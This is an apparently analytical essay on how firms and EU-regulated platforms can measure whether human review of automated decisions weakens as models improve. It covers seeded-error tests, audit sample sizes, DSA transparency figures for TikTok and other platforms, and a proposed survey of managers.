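Hours spent checking don't show how many errors reviewers find. A firm can measure that by planting errors in the work they review before and after a model upgrade, drawing both sets at random from the same collection. If reviewers spend the same hours but catch a smaller share of the planted errors, they are probably paying less attention. If the hours and the share caught both fall, a smaller budget may explain both.

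Reviewers might also catch fewer errors because the new model's mistakes are harder to see. The firm can test this by seeding reviewers' work with real errors from both models during the same weeks. A lower catch rate for the new model's errors would mean they are harder to see, since the reviewers and their workload would be the same.

About 200 seeded errors in each period would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. But seeding can make reviewers more alert. At 10,000 decisions a week, a model with a 0.02% error rate makes about two errors a week, so 200 seeded errors in one week would outnumber the real ones by 100 to one. If the firm seeds one decision in 1,000 instead, each period has to last 20 weeks. Seeded errors would still be five times as common as real ones, so the test may overstate the usual catch rate.

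Gan and Gan propose following people over time and linking records of their work to repeated detection tests. This could show whether cutting back on checking also erodes reviewers' skill, which one test before and one after an upgrade might miss.

### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

Random audits of accepted outputs measure the residual error rate directly. If that rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n audited outputs is (1 − r)^n, or about exp(−nr). This chance is 5% when nr is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r after n clean audits is about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.02% at that confidence level therefore takes about 15,000 clean audits, which cost $75,000 at $5 each.

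The audit can easily fail even if the firm is within the limit. If the true residual error rate is 0.01%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that all 15,000 outputs are clean. If the auditors find one error, they need to check about 23,700 outputs in total to support the same claim. These figures assume that the auditors miss no errors.

Measuring a change in the residual rate is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, a study needs about 235,000 audits before the upgrade and another 235,000 after it. One firm is unlikely to pay for that many, but 100 firms could each audit 2,350 outputs per period and pool the results.

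Auditors can also sample more heavily where errors are more likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows in simulations that using a trained classifier to sample this way makes it much cheaper to estimate how many violations a platform misses. Suppose a million accepted outputs contain 200 errors, and a classifier flags 10,000 outputs that include 160 of them. Auditing 1,500 flagged outputs would find about 24 errors, while auditing 1,500 outputs at random would probably find none. But the other 40 errors are spread over 990,000 unflagged outputs, so auditors still need a large random sample to estimate how many errors the classifier misses.

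### What the EU's platform reports can show

The best public data on both staffing and accuracy comes from reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must state every six months how many people moderate their content and how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which these platforms first used for the second half of 2025.

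TikTok's staffing and automation figures fit substitution, but its accuracy figures don't form a consistent series. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the company had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. Social Media Today reports that two years later TikTok had 3,738, or 41% fewer, and made 94.1% of its removals without human review.

| Period | TikTok's moderators for the EU | Published accuracy of automated moderation |
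|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 98.6% |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 99.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 91.8% |

The 2024 figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the reported accuracy was 91.8%, which would mean that the error rate had risen tenfold. More likely, TikTok measured something different once the common template applied.

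TikTok had changed its definition of accuracy before. Its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 counted the items that users appealed and TikTok did not reinstate, and put accuracy at about 94%. The report for the following quarter counted the items for which the original decision stood, and put accuracy at 98.6%.

TikTok's figures for late 2024 and late 2025 give a negative β only because of a change in reporting. The reported error rate rose about ninefold while the reported moderator count fell by 37%, which gives a β of about −0.2 when headcount is used in place of hours. Taken at face value, that would suggest that better models call for more moderators.

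Under the common template, platforms are also asked to report precision (the share of automated removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system removed). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025, including these five.

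| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's system could miss nearly half of all violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%, because violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that removes nothing is right 99.9% of the time. Precision and recall are more useful, but platforms may calculate them differently, so the table isn't a reliable ranking.

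The law doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform can base its accuracy figure on complaints, so granting fewer complaints makes its system look more accurate. They propose using successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those decisions because they were wrong, at least 4.7% of its removals were mistakes. This count can prove that a platform missed a 3% error target, but a low count can't prove that it met the target, because many users never appeal. Appeals against removals also don't reveal harmful posts that the system left up.

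The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Act. That share isn't the platforms' error rate, because users are more likely to appeal decisions that seem wrong.

The staffing figures have problems too. Trujillo and colleagues note that the counts by language can include the same moderator several times, and Facebook and Instagram share their moderators. The reports give the number of people but not the hours they spend checking automated decisions. The number of moderation actions is also uncertain. TikTok reported 259 million that it took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the EU's public database contains only 169 million for the same period.

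The reports could be more useful if platforms filled them in properly. They should give accuracy by language, but for late 2025 only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 official EU languages. Automated moderation probably improves sooner in some languages than in others, so a researcher could test whether a platform cuts its Finnish moderators' hours after the Finnish error rate falls, using its other languages for comparison. Platforms would also have to report hours of checking and how many seeded errors their moderators catch.

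### Asking managers directly

A survey experiment can vary the error rate without changing anything else. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) come close to this design. They surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and randomly assigned each to imagine needing extra capacity for either standardized or complex entry-level tasks. The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to review the AI's output, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

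Among the 1,205 managers in the main analysis of this question, the average rating for standardized tasks was 4.32, and complexity raised the rating by about 0.15 points. Managers could have rated complex tasks higher because they expected more errors, more serious errors or errors that are harder to spot, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a more accurate model.

A new version could describe the same task to all managers but randomly vary the AI's stated error rate (one in 50, 500 or 5,000 cases) and the cost of an error (€1,000 or €10,000). Managers should state how many minutes they would have someone spend on each output, because the average rating is already 4.32 out of 5, which leaves little room for higher ratings. Their answers could be used to estimate both β and δ, and would show whether managers treat a tenfold drop in the error rate like a tenfold drop in the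 cost of an error.

The survey reaches the right people, since 73% of respondents in an earlier round were chief executives or board members. But managers may spend less on review than they say they would, and they can't report how carefully their reviewers will read. The survey would therefore work best alongside a study of real upgrades.

### What each position predicts

The table shows what each position predicts when the error rate falls.

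| | Better models justify less oversight | Better models call for more oversight | Oversight stays useful but is harder to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per decision | Falls, eventually to zero | Holds or rises as firms automate riskier work | Rises if the firm pays for attention, falls to zero if it gives up |
| Total spending | Falls, unless volume grows enough | Rises, unless firms skip checks | Follows spending per decision if volume is fixed |
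| Catch rate | Falls with spending | Falls if reviewers can't keep up | Falls even if hours don't, unless the firm pays more |
| Residual errors | Usually the same or fewer per decision | More in total if volume outgrows checking | More than if the firm could see effort |

A fall in review hours on unchanged work would fit the first column, but it would also fit the third if the firm has given up on motivating its reviewers. A researcher could tell these apart by paying for seeded errors at a random half of the firms. If those firms keep reviewing while the others stop, the cost of motivating reviewers was the obstacle. If both groups stop, review was probably no longer worth its cost.
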